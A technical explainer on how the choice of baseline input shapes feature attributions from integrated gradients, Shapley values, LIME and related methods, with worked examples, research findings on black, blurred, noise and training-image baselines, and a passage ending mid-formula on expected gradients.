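# Choosing the baseline input for feature attribution in images, text and time series

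## What a baseline is and why attribution methods need one

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, one reading in a time series) a score for how much it raised or lowered that output. The list of scores is called the attribution, and people usually draw it as a heatmap over the image or text. Developers use attributions to debug a model and to find out what it relies on. If a network grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, a heatmap can also show doctors the lesions behind a grade.

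Most attribution methods compare the input with a second input, the baseline (some papers call it the reference), which represents the absence of information. The baseline may be a black image for a photograph, a row of zero vectors or placeholder words for a sentence, or a flat line for a heart recording. The scores depend on the baseline, so two analysts who explain the same prediction of the same model from different baselines can credit different features, even if both calculate the scores correctly.

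Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline. For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, an attribution of F(x) relative to x′ is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output. They justify using a baseline by pointing out that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. This comparison is difficult with a neural network because the network needs a number for every input feature. Nobody can remove a pixel from a photograph and run the network on the rest without retraining it, so another value has to replace that pixel's value.

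### Why the gradient is not enough

The gradient, one of the earliest attribution methods, is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. It needs no baseline and takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. But a feature's slope is not its contribution to the output, even in a linear model. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment than in the first. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final sum and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both contributions are measured against a baseline,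 which here is an investor who put in nothing.

In a linear model one can repair the gradient by multiplying it by the value of the feature. In a neural network that repair can fail completely, as a one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

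Suppose a function of one feature, x, equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only feature. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives x a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues rule out this result with a formal requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

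This problem is called saturation. The output depends heavily on a feature but has levelled off by the time the feature reaches its actual value. Even smooth functions can saturate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only about 0.034 at x = 1. Real image classifiers behave in much the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from a baseline image and recorded the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. The output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed, so the gradient at the finished photograph is small even for pixels on which the classification depends.

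### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For an image with a black baseline, α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The attribution for feature i is the average gradient of the output with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by the feature's change from x′ to x.

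The scores then satisfy completeness, which means they sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To prove this, let g(α) be the output at the point α. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of the partial derivative times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the integrated gradients on the right.

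Applied to f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the method gives an answer that depends on the starting point:

- From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1.
- From a baseline of 0.5, the slope is 1 on the first third of the line. The average is 1/3, the distance is 1.5, and the attribution is 0.5.
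- From a baseline of 1, the whole line lies on the flat part, and the attribution is 0.

All three results are correct in that each equals f(2) minus f at the baseline. But a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of zero, the same misleading result as the plain gradient. Integration avoids the saturation problem only if the path starts before the output levels off.

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

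$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps from baseline 0, the example's score is 0.8, because two of the five points (0.4 and 0.8) fall on the sloping part. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a machine-translation network, which was more nonlinear. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. This check detects only numerical error. From baseline 1, the example passes it exactly, because the score and the difference are both 0.

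### The reference in other methods

Occlusion, the most direct of the alternatives, replaces a feature, runs the model again and takes the drop in output as the feature's score. The early version for image networks slid a grey patch across the picture, while Ancona and colleagues use a version that sets one feature at a time to zero. The grey or zero value is the baseline, and it replaces only part of the input at a time.

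DeepLIFT, a faster method related to integrated gradients, first runs the network on a reference input and records the value of every internal unit. It then works backwards from the output, replacing the slope at each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the ReLU example with reference 0, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output changes from 1 to 0, a ratio of 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so multiplying this ratio by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

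Shapley-based methods come from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

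where N is the set of all features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when one puts the features in random order, so φᵢ is the average amount by which adding feature i changes the output, over all orders. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ values of v, and beyond about 20 features programs generally resort to sampling.

The attributions then depend on how v(S) is defined, because a model cannot produce an output from only part of an input. One option fills the absent features from a single baseline. Another fills them from many inputs in a data set, called the background data, and averages the outputs. A conditional version averages only over inputs that are plausible given the features that are present, which requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey point out that the background and conditional versions agree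 in general only if the features are independent, which they seldom are in real data, and report an ongoing dispute over which to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour background filling for almost every purpose, arguing that conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, reply that background filling tests the model on combinations of features that never occur.

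Shapley values and integrated gradients both need a baseline to produce scores, but they can produce different scores from the same baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both features have been switched from their baseline values to their input values, and each feature is switched second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that a preference for one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

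Users of gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation don't choose a baseline, but Ancona and colleagues show that both methods can be read as using zero. Gradient-times-input is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and a single step. That step is taken at the input itself, which is why the method gives a score of 0 in the ReLU example. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and distributes it backwards through the layers, in proportion to what each unit passed on. Ancona and colleagues prove that its common "epsilon" variant equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the slope. DeepLIFT uses the same ratio when its reference values are set to zero. In networks that have no additive constants and whose units return 0 for 0, the epsilon variant gives the same results as DeepLIFT with a zero input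 as its baseline.

An all-zero input is a convenient baseline. If a network has no additive constants (biases) and its units return 0 for 0, this input gives an output of exactly zero for every class. Networks with biases often come close, and Ancona and colleagues call the choice reasonable, although arbitrary. What zero represents depends on how the data were scaled. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they set the background to −1 and the pen stroke to 1, so zero is a mid-grey halfway between the two.

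An implicit baseline of zero can also occur at an intermediate layer of a network, where it is harder to interpret. Cui and Fan (2026) raise this objection to ODAM in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. ODAM explains object detectors by multiplying gradients by the activations of an intermediate layer, so its implicit baseline is a layer of zeros. No one can name an image that would produce such a layer, so it is unclear what the photograph is being compared with in the heatmap.

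### Two demands on a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues ask that a baseline convey "a complete absence of signal" and that the model's output at the baseline be near zero. When that output is near zero, completeness makes the scores sum to roughly the model's output for the input being explained, so one can read them as shares of the prediction without thinking about the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues require a baseline to contain no signal, as well as to produce a near-zero output, because they want the pattern in an attribution to come from the input alone. A tiny, carefully designed perturbation to a photograph of a microscope can bring a network's score for "elephant" to zero. This adversarial example, an input built to produce a chosen output, would pass the near-zero test as a baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, but the resulting heatmap could still carry traces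 of the microscope. For object recognition they suggest the black image, and for text the all-zero embedding, where an embedding is the vector a language model uses to represent a token. They admit that the zero embedding is not a valid input to a text network.

Cui and Fan reject the requirement that a baseline produce a near-zero output. They argue that it works for classifiers because the final step pushes most class scores towards zero anyway, but an object detector also outputs box coordinates. When they fed a black image to DETR, a well-known detector, it still produced boxes and class scores, and finding an image whose box coordinates are all zero would mean running the network in reverse. They propose choosing the baseline by looking only at the input, and reading the attribution scores as an explanation of the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.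 This reading is sound and follows directly from completeness, and anyone explaining a predicted temperature or price needs it too. Their case for the all-zero image as the natural starting point is weaker, because it assumes that people and models both treat pixel values as counted up from 0, which does not fit a network trained on pixels rescaled to between −1 and 1.

Even when a baseline with an output of exactly zero is easy to find, requiring a zero output does little to determine the feature scores. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ has an output of 3 at the input (3, 1), and any point where either feature is 0 is a zero-output baseline. The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input runs through the points (3α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this line, the slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which averages 0.5, and x₁ changes by 3, so x₁ scores 1.5. The slope with respect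 to x₂ equals x₁, which averages 1.5, and x₂ changes by 1, so x₂ also scores 1.5. From the baseline (3, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so it scores 0 and x₂ scores 3. From (0, 1), x₁ scores 3 and x₂ scores 0.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If x₁ is hours worked and x₂ is the hourly wage, the output of 3 is what someone earns for three hours at a wage of 1. Compared with no hours and no wage, the two features split the credit evenly. Compared with three hours of unpaid work, the wage gets all the credit, and compared with the same wage and no hours, the hours get all of it. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with this function at (1, 1) and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its baseline. Shapley values computed from the three baselines match the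 table, so switching to them doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline. Occlusion with zero gives 3 to each feature, a total of 6 for an output of 3, because removing either feature reduces the output to zero.

All three rows of the table satisfy the axioms behind integrated gradients, so the axioms cannot show which row is right. Besides completeness and sensitivity, they require that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores, that a feature the function ignores scores zero, and that the scores of a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. A theorem by Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input always meet these requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues add symmetry, which requires two features to score the same if they play the same part in the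 function and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Among single paths, only the straight line guarantees this. Together the axioms determine the formula for integrated gradients, but they hold for any baseline x′ used in it.

### What counts as absent

Choosing between the rows requires a view, from outside the mathematics, of what it means for a feature to be missing (called missingness in the literature). In a game, a player can be left out, but a model always needs a value for each feature, and any value may carry information. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. If the model has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, it will treat a placeholder of 0 as an emergency. If a patient's reading really were 0, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give blood sugar a score of exactly 0, because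 the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) vanishes, even though such a reading would be fatal. More generally, Ancona and colleagues note that the baseline has to come from the same space as the inputs, so nothing distinguishes a placeholder for a missing feature from a real feature that happens to have that value.

A second difficulty is that attribution methods can use model outputs on inputs unlike the training data. The output on such an out-of-distribution input may mean little, because training never constrained it. If two features are always equal in the data, the combination (1, 0) does not occur, and a score computed from the model's output there rests on extrapolation. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem against Shapley methods, which feed the model mixtures of input and baseline, and speculated that the mixtures could produce artefacts. Integrated gradients can have the same problem.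 Sturmfels and colleagues note that the half-faded images along its straight-line path usually fall outside the training distribution too. A more realistic baseline does not simply remove the problem. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a paper on tumour detection in microscope slides, reports that a zero vector can fall outside the distribution and carry an unintended meaning, while the average of the data set leans towards the most common class. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many real inputs used as baselines, which replaces the choice of one baseline with the choice of a distribution.

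Some of the confusion comes from the word "uninformative", which Tan (2022) separates into three meanings in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. An input can be uninformative to humans, like a black image or random noise. It can be uninformative with respect to the data, like the average of the training set, which favours no particular example. Or it can be uninformative to the model, meaning that the model's output for that input favours no answer.

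An input can be a baseline in one of these senses but not in another. Tan gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. A black image shows nothing to a person, but for this classifier it is the clearest possible evidence of "black", so a heatmap that used it as the baseline would explain "white" by comparison with "black". Tan observes that most baselines in use suit human intuition and that hardly anyone had proposed one for the model. He suggests searching for the input that makes the model's class probabilities as even as possible. Models that predict a quantity have no class probabilities, and the other two meanings may not help much either, because a system such as the atmosphere is always in some state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls a "null" state ambiguous for such systems and lists several candidates that suit different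 aims, including the climatological mean for the day and a reference forecast.

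## The black image in object recognition

Sundararajan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on two image networks, using a black image as the baseline for both. One was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they computed every pixel's attribution for the highest-scoring class, using a baseline in which "all pixel intensities are zero". They then summed each pixel's attributions across its colour channels and scaled the pixel by the total. For comparison, they made the same pictures using the gradient multiplied by the image. They judged by eye, on a handful of photographs, that integrated gradients brought out the distinctive parts of the object better.

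The other network graded diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. Attributions were negative inside each lesion and positive on its rim, so Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives several reasons for choosing black besides its near-zero score. A black image is a valid input to an image network, and people also take it to show nothing. The paper notes that an image of random noise contains no objects either, but suggests that black should give cleaner pictures of edges. A cleaner heatmap isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the model, though. Black remained the standard choice, and *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) still explains it by the near-zero prediction, while noting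 that many works dispute the choice.

### Why black objects get no credit

If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, integrated gradients gives it a score of zero because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, even if the network's output depends on that pixel.

A model with one pixel is enough to show the problem. Let x run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the model detect darkness:

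f(x) = 1 − x.

For a black pixel, x = 0 and the output is 1, its maximum. The slope is −1 everywhere, so the attribution is (0 − x′) · (−1) = x′.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (x′ = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (x′ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (x′ = 1) | 0 | 1 |

The black baseline already has the highest score, so there is no difference to attribute. Checking that the baseline's output is near zero would have revealed this problem and shown that white was a better choice. With more pixels, a black baseline can pass this check and still attribute nothing to a dark pixel that affects the output. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) responds to a bright pixel beside a dark one, and its output is 1 for the input (1, 0). All-black and all-white baselines both give an output of exactly 0. With the black baseline, only x₁ changes,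 so the bright pixel receives the whole score of 1, whereas with the white baseline only x₂ changes and the dark pixel receives the whole score.

Dark pixels that are not black can receive a score of the wrong sign. If the darkness detector is given x = 0.2, its output is 0.8, but the attribution from a black baseline is −0.2 because the pixel is slightly brighter than the baseline. The retina result therefore has a second possible explanation. Some lesions of diabetic retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages, are darker than the tissue around them. If the network used this darkness as evidence of disease, the interiors of the lesions could also receive negative scores. Sundararajan and colleagues report only the black baseline for these photographs, and a white one would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

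Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee demonstrate the problem on real photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Inception V4 correctly recognised a killer whale with high confidence, but the heatmap left out the black parts of the animal. Their interactive figure lets the reader pick a colour from a photograph and use it as a uniform baseline. Pixels of that colour then drop out of the heatmap, even when they belong to the main object. They call the method blind to the baseline colour, a defect of any single-colour baseline.

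Other groups, using different networks, also found that a black baseline gives dark objects too little attribution. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a black beetle whose centre receives no attribution, while bright pixels in the background do. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) report that heatmaps from a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. They also object that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks, so comparing an input with it seems irrelevant.

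A black baseline forces a pixel's score to zero only if the pixel is exactly black, and few pixels in black fur or skin are exactly black. It scales down the scores of near-black pixels. A pixel with a value of 0.05 needs an average gradient 20 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same score.

### Whether black pixels deserve a score

Sturmfels and colleagues also present a defence of this behaviour, which is that the baseline represents missing features and an attribution method should not credit them. On this view, a score of zero for black pixels follows from the definition of a baseline and needs no correction.

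The defence works only if black means "missing" in the data. It is most plausible for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in white on black, where black means no ink. Even there, missing ink can be evidence. Closing the gaps on the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8, so a good classifier has reason to use those gaps, but a black baseline gives them a score of zero. The defence fails outright for the killer whale because the black pixels show the animal's skin, and it also fails outright for the blood-sugar reading of 0.

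The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also affects pixels that aren't black, because it copies the photograph's brightness into the heatmap. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) noticed this in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, while responding to a claim that attributions hardly change when random weights replace a network's trained ones. The claim rested on a high rank correlation between the two sets of scores on MNIST. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and those pixels score zero for both networks, which raises the correlation regardless of the other pixels. Two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half the entries in each are set to zero at the same positions.

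When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation between attributions from the trained and randomised networks dropped sharply but levelled off at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication of the gradients by the image. Two lists of random gradients, each multiplied by the same digit image, have an average correlation of 0.424 when signs are ignored. With signs kept, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks fell to 0, so integrated gradients does depend on the trained weights, as they argue. But a heatmap of absolute values from a black baseline will tend to reproduce the bright shapes in a picture even if the network has learned nothing, so a recognisable outline is weak evidence about the model.

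Other faults in these heatmaps come from the path and would remain with a different baseline. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues kept the black baseline and studied why background pixels receive scattered scores. For one photograph, the output barely changed after the first 30% of the straight line from black, but the gradients stayed large, mostly in directions unrelated to the brightening of the image. These gradients did not cancel out over the rest of the line, so irrelevant pixels accumulated scores. The paper's method changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, for example the lowest 10%. This reduces background noise in the heatmaps, but a black pixel still scores zero because its value never differs from the baseline.

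### When zero is not black

Programs usually normalise pixel values before feeding them to a network, by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average brightness is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.225, black becomes (0 − 0.45)/0.225 = −2, white becomes about 2.4, and 0 stands for a medium grey. An analyst who fills the baseline with zeros after this step compares the photograph with a grey image. Black objects can then receive credit and grey ones lose it, the reverse of what a reader would expect from a "black baseline".

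Published descriptions don't always make clear whether the baseline was black or grey. Goh and colleagues call theirs "zero (black image)", but they also set the strength of their added noise by the average values of the inputs after normalisation. Dark objects are missing from their heatmaps, which suggests that the image was truly black, though the description would also fit a grey one.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned the difference between zero and black into an experiment. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, which reached 98.3% accuracy. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To make the second network behave identically, they changed only the biases in its first layer. If a unit in the first network computes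 wᵀx + b, and m is the shift added to every image, the matching unit in the second network gets the bias b − wᵀm. On the shifted image it computes

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b,

which is the same value as before. Every later layer therefore receives the same numbers, and both the predictions and the gradients agree for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should agree too, a requirement they call input invariance.

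Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline failed this test, producing different heatmaps for the two networks. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so in the second network the white pen strokes equal the baseline and score zero. With a baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings, the heatmaps were identical. The plain gradient also passed. Gradient-times-input failed, as expected, because it has an implicit baseline of zero.

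Kindermans and colleagues then found shifts that defeat the black baseline as well. They added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and corrected the biases as before, and the boxes appeared in the heatmaps. In another version they chose the heatmap in advance. For a target heatmap ŝ, they calculated the shift

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x,$$

with the division done pixel by pixel, so that the gradient times the shifted input equals ŝ. With a hand-drawn cat as the target, and the shift limited to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with either baseline showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Of the attribution methods in the test, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It derives its reference from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't change.

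The black baseline fails here because Kindermans and colleagues filled it with a single lowest value, while the shift had turned a black background into a pattern. Had they added the same shift to the baseline, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) would have remained x − x′ and the attribution would not have changed. Adding a cat to every image is artificial, but subtracting the average training image pixel by pixel is a real preparation step that also shifts the data by a pattern. An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the baseline as a picture and preparing it the same way as the photographs. Kindermans and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that a person would notice a cat in a heatmap, but might not notice a similar distortion in the explanation of an audio or language model.

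### Blacked-out patches

Integrated gradients fades the whole photograph in from black. Occlusion, many Shapley-based methods and LIME black out some parts and leave the others at full brightness. LIME blacks out random patches in many copies of a photograph, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and uses that model's weights as the scores. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how the black patches themselves affect a prediction.

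Jain and colleagues divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of the squares. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network slides filters across the picture and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they blacked out the removed squares. A vision transformer first turns each square into a token that also encodes its position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. They could therefore delete the tokens for the removed squares without supplying replacement values, which is an exception to the rule that a model needs a value for every feature.

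When Jain and colleagues blacked out half the squares at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph with black squares scattered over it looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network appears to have classified the pattern of the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original predictions much longer, and when they did change, they tended to move to a related class.

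They found the same in a more practical test on 21,634 photographs containing people from the MS-COCO data set. They removed the people and checked whether the networks still named the same other objects. ResNet-50 changed its answers about those objects more often than the transformer did, so an analyst using black masks could wrongly conclude that ResNet-50 had relied on the people to recognise the objects.

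The bias is only partly due to the colour black. Replacing the squares with the data set's average colour, a random colour or randomly coloured pixels gave very similar results, and blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it. The type of network matters more. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for the transformer instead of deleting tokens, it did worse than with deletion but still far better than ResNet-50.

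The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the highest-scoring squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. The transformer's explanations with deleted tokens agreed perfectly, but only because deletion uses no replacement colour, so the agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

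Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half the squares blacked out removed most of the bias, because such images were no longer unusual for the network. But the analyst is then explaining a different network from the one in use. Deleting tokens avoids this problem but doesn't work with integrated gradients, because that method needs intermediate inputs between the baseline and the photograph, and a token can only be present or absent.

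### Averaging a black and a white baseline

A simple response to colour blindness is to compute integrated gradients twice, from a black and from a white baseline, and combine the results. Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *XRAI*, use this as the first step of a method that scores whole regions of a photograph. They argue that it gives every pixel an equal chance to contribute, because a pixel with value x between 0 and 1 is at distance x from black and 1 − x from white, and these distances add up to 1. They prefer it to random noise baselines, which give a different heatmap on every run and can leave patterns of their own. In their beetle photograph, combining the two baselines gave scores to both the dark and the bright pixels.

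In the paper's tests, the pair of baselines gave a modest gain over black alone. On ImageNet photographs with the objects marked out, a score for how well the heatmap separates object from background rose from 0.710 to 0.729. The pair also did better than black in a test that restores the highest-scored parts of a blurred photograph, although an average over four noise baselines beat the pair on ResNet-50 and roughly matched it on Inception.

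The argument about distances leaves out their signs. The factor in the formula is x for the black baseline and x − 1 for the white one, so one is positive and the other negative. For the darkness detector f(x) = 1 − x, averaging the two attributions gives a black pixel (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, compared with 0 from the black baseline alone. But a pixel at x = 0.5 gets −0.5 from black and 0.5 from white, which average to 0. In any linear model, averaging the two gives the same attribution as a single grey baseline at 0.5, so grey pixels at that value, rather than black ones, get zero attribution.

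Averaging can work better for nonlinear models, because the gradients along the lines from the black and white images to the photograph differ and need not cancel. For x₁(1 − x₂) at (1, 0), the average is 0.5 for the bright pixel and 0.5 for the dark one, which is fairer because the model needs both. The averaged scores sum to the output for the photograph minus the average of the outputs for the black and white images, so an analyst has to check the model's output at both. Sturmfels and colleagues doubt that averaging over constant colours is a natural step, and ask which colours to choose and why.

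## Blurred, noisy and real images in place of the black one

Any single-colour baseline hides pixels of its own colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues tried five other kinds of baseline image on Inception V4 in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Unlike the input that Tan searches for, all five can be built without using the model. Each represents missing pixels differently.

### Baselines made from the photograph

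The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image that differs most from the photograph, with differences summed over all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every value below 0.5 becomes 1 and every value above 0.5 becomes 0, so each pixel differs from its baseline value by at least 0.5. For the function x₁(1 − x₂) at (1, 0), a black or white baseline gives only one of the two pixels a nonzero score. The maximum-distance baseline is (0, 1), which gives each pixel a score of 0.5.

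The drawback is that this baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such an image carries a lot of information about the original, so the scores no longer compare the photograph with an absence of information. A person can read a handwritten digit in its negative, and a network may be able to as well. If it can, its output hardly differs between the two images, and completeness requires the scores to sum to that small difference.

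A blurred copy of the photograph comes closer to what people mean by missing information. Fong and Vedaldi had already used blur to delete parts of images, and Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from them. What is missing here is detail, while the rough layout and colours remain. The scores therefore favour detail. Take a row of six pixels that crosses from a black area into a white one, and blur it by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

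| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two pixels at the edge can get a nonzero score. In the killer whale image, the middle of a large black patch stays black under a moderate blur, so it gets no more credit than it did with the black baseline. The middle of a large white patch stays white, so it now loses its credit too. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a similar bias in blur integrated gradients, a competitor to their own method. Blur integrated gradients sharpens a blurred copy step by step instead of following the straight line, and its scores gathered along the outlines of objects.

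The analyst must also choose the blur's width. A narrow blur may leave the object recognisable, which brings back the problem of a baseline with a high output. A wide blur approaches a uniform colour. Sturmfels and colleagues used a width of 20 in their tests and called their settings "somewhat arbitrary".

### Random noise

The uniform baseline gives each pixel a random value, with all valid values equally likely, so a missing pixel is one that could have any colour. This baseline doesn't favour edges or hide one fixed colour, but a single draw gives too little credit to pixels at random places, where the noise lands near the photograph's own value. For a pixel value between 0.05 and 0.95, the chance of landing within 0.05 of it is 10%. One colour channel of a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 values, so around 5,000 of them would lose most of their credit, and a second draw would hide a different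 5,000.

The Gaussian baseline adds normally distributed noise to each pixel of the photograph and clips values that fall outside the valid range. It treats a missing pixel as one whose value is known only roughly, with the standard deviation σ setting the degree of uncertainty. For very large σ, the result approaches uniform noise. For small σ, the baseline is a slightly grainy copy of the photograph, and the network's output has often levelled off there. The whole path can then lie in the saturated region that integrated gradients was designed to avoid. A single Gaussian draw also has random blind spots where the noise barely changes a pixel, and when σ is small it has more of them than uniform noise.

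Both kinds of noise treat pixels as independent, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar values. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore also used training images as baselines, which treats a missing pixel as one whose value is unknown but follows the same distribution as the data. The network has learned to handle images like these baselines, but not the blends of two photographs along the path. A single training image makes a poor baseline because it contains objects of its own. The heatmap for a goldfinch would depend on whether the baseline showed a bus or another bird, so this choice makes sense only with many randomly drawn images.

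### Expected gradients

The remedy for random blind spots is to draw many baselines and average the scores. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this as using the whole distribution as the baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applies the same averaging beyond integrated gradients, to DeepLIFT and the Shapley value, so that one baseline is less likely to dominate the result.

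For integrated gradients, the average over a distribution D with density p_D is

$$\phi_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\, p_D(x')\, dx' = \int (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\; p_D(x')\, dx'$$

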